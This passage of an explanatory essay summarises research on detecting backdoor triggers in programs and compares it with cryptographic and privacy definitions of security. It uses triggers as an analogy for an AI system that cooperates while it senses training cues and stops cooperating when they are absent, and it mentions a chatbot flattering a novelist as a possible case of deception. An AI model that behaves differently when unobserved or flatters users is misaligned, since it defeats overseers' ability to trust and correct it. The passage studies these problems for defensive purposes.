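These limits are serious, but they differ from the counterexamples to k-anonymity. Differential privacy doesn't need an extra condition to handle a strange table, because its guarantee already covers every table. Critics instead argue about whether it guarantees the right thing and how large ε should be.

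### Detecting one altered answer

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies when a defender can detect the secret input, called the trigger, on which someone has altered a program to misbehave. In the paper's game, an attacker chooses a program that answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker alters the program so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a share p of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to tell which.

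She can examine the program's code, and she only has to judge the input in front of her. Earlier research had shown that she may have no chance of telling whether a program contains a trigger without a particular input to examine.

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the result depends on how flexible the allowed programs are, as measured by the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the programs can produce every possible combination of answers. Programs that output yes for everyone above some age have d = 1, because none of them can output yes for a 30-year-old and no for a 40-year-old. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dp, and that the attacker can limit her to 1 − (d − 1)p/2, though she can always get 50 percent by guessing.

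With d = 100 and alterations on one input in a million, she can win at least 99.85 percent of the time. With alterations on one input in a hundred, the attacker can hold her to 50.5 percent. So rarer failures are easier to detect in this game, whereas they are harder to find by testing random inputs. To check an input, she predicts the program's answer from its answers to a small random sample of other inputs. She repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the program's actual answer differs from the vote. Because the alterations are so rare, most of her samples contain no altered answers, and her predictions follow the original program.

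This method can take far too long, and sometimes no fast method exists. If certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold, an attacker can alter a general program on a single input and scramble its code so well that no fast defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited time could still detect it.

Christiano and colleagues also show that fast detection is sometimes possible when fast learning isn't, but their example uses a random oracle, and they call it "somewhat contrived." For decision trees, a more natural example, they show only that detection is faster than any method of learning the tree from its answers. Fast learning may also be possible. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If the inputs are uniformly random, the chance of reaching a particular leaf that requires checking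 17 different bits is 1 in 2^17, or about 1 in 131,000.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. The defender rejects an input if at most 1 in 100,000 inputs reach its leaf, which means its path has at least 17 questions. In an unaltered tree, at most 1 percent of inputs reach such leaves, since 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01. If the attacker changed fewer than one answer in ten billion, the trigger must have a path that long in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger has one in the original at most 1 percent of the time, so at least 99 percent of the time it has one in the altered tree and the defender rejects it. She detects the trigger by checking how the tree reached its answer, without running the tree on any other input.

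Christiano and colleagues study triggers as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates while subtle cues suggest that it is in training and stops when those cues are missing. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because the situations in which such a system misbehaves need not be random. They also distrust defenses that rely on learning what a normal system would do, since a similar learning process may have produced the bad system. They are more hopeful about methods like the one for decision trees, but have few examples. However, developers can examine the whole training process, which might help even if the finished system is hard to understand.

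### Knowing when the attacker has won

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, describe two checks on a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that Bob can detect changes caused by noise on the line. With a 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message passes about once in four billion. But someone who intercepts the message can change it and calculate a new checksum, so the altered message always passes. Alice can prevent this with a message authentication code, which requires a secret key that only she and Bob have.

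This repair is possible because Alice and Bob know exactly what they must prevent, which is Bob accepting a message Alice didn't send. Canetti and colleagues define security with the same clarity, requiring that a quick calculation can determine whether an attack succeeded. Cryptographers agree on whether a contrived attack works, even if they disagree about whether anyone will ever use it.

The two fields failed in different ways. The random oracle model had a clear goal but relied on an unrealistic assumption about hash functions. k-anonymity had a clear test but the wrong goal. It kept people from picking out Carol's record, but what mattered was what they could learn about her. Differential privacy succeeded by stating a better goal.

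Researchers who want to define deception haven't yet agreed on a goal to test their definitions against. If a definition doesn't count a chatbot's flattery of a novelist as deception, they can't tell whether the definition has failed or is right to exclude it. For some narrower problems, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, a failure is as clear as a forged message. But Bob can check a message with his key, while the people watching the diamond have only a video that the thief has faked.
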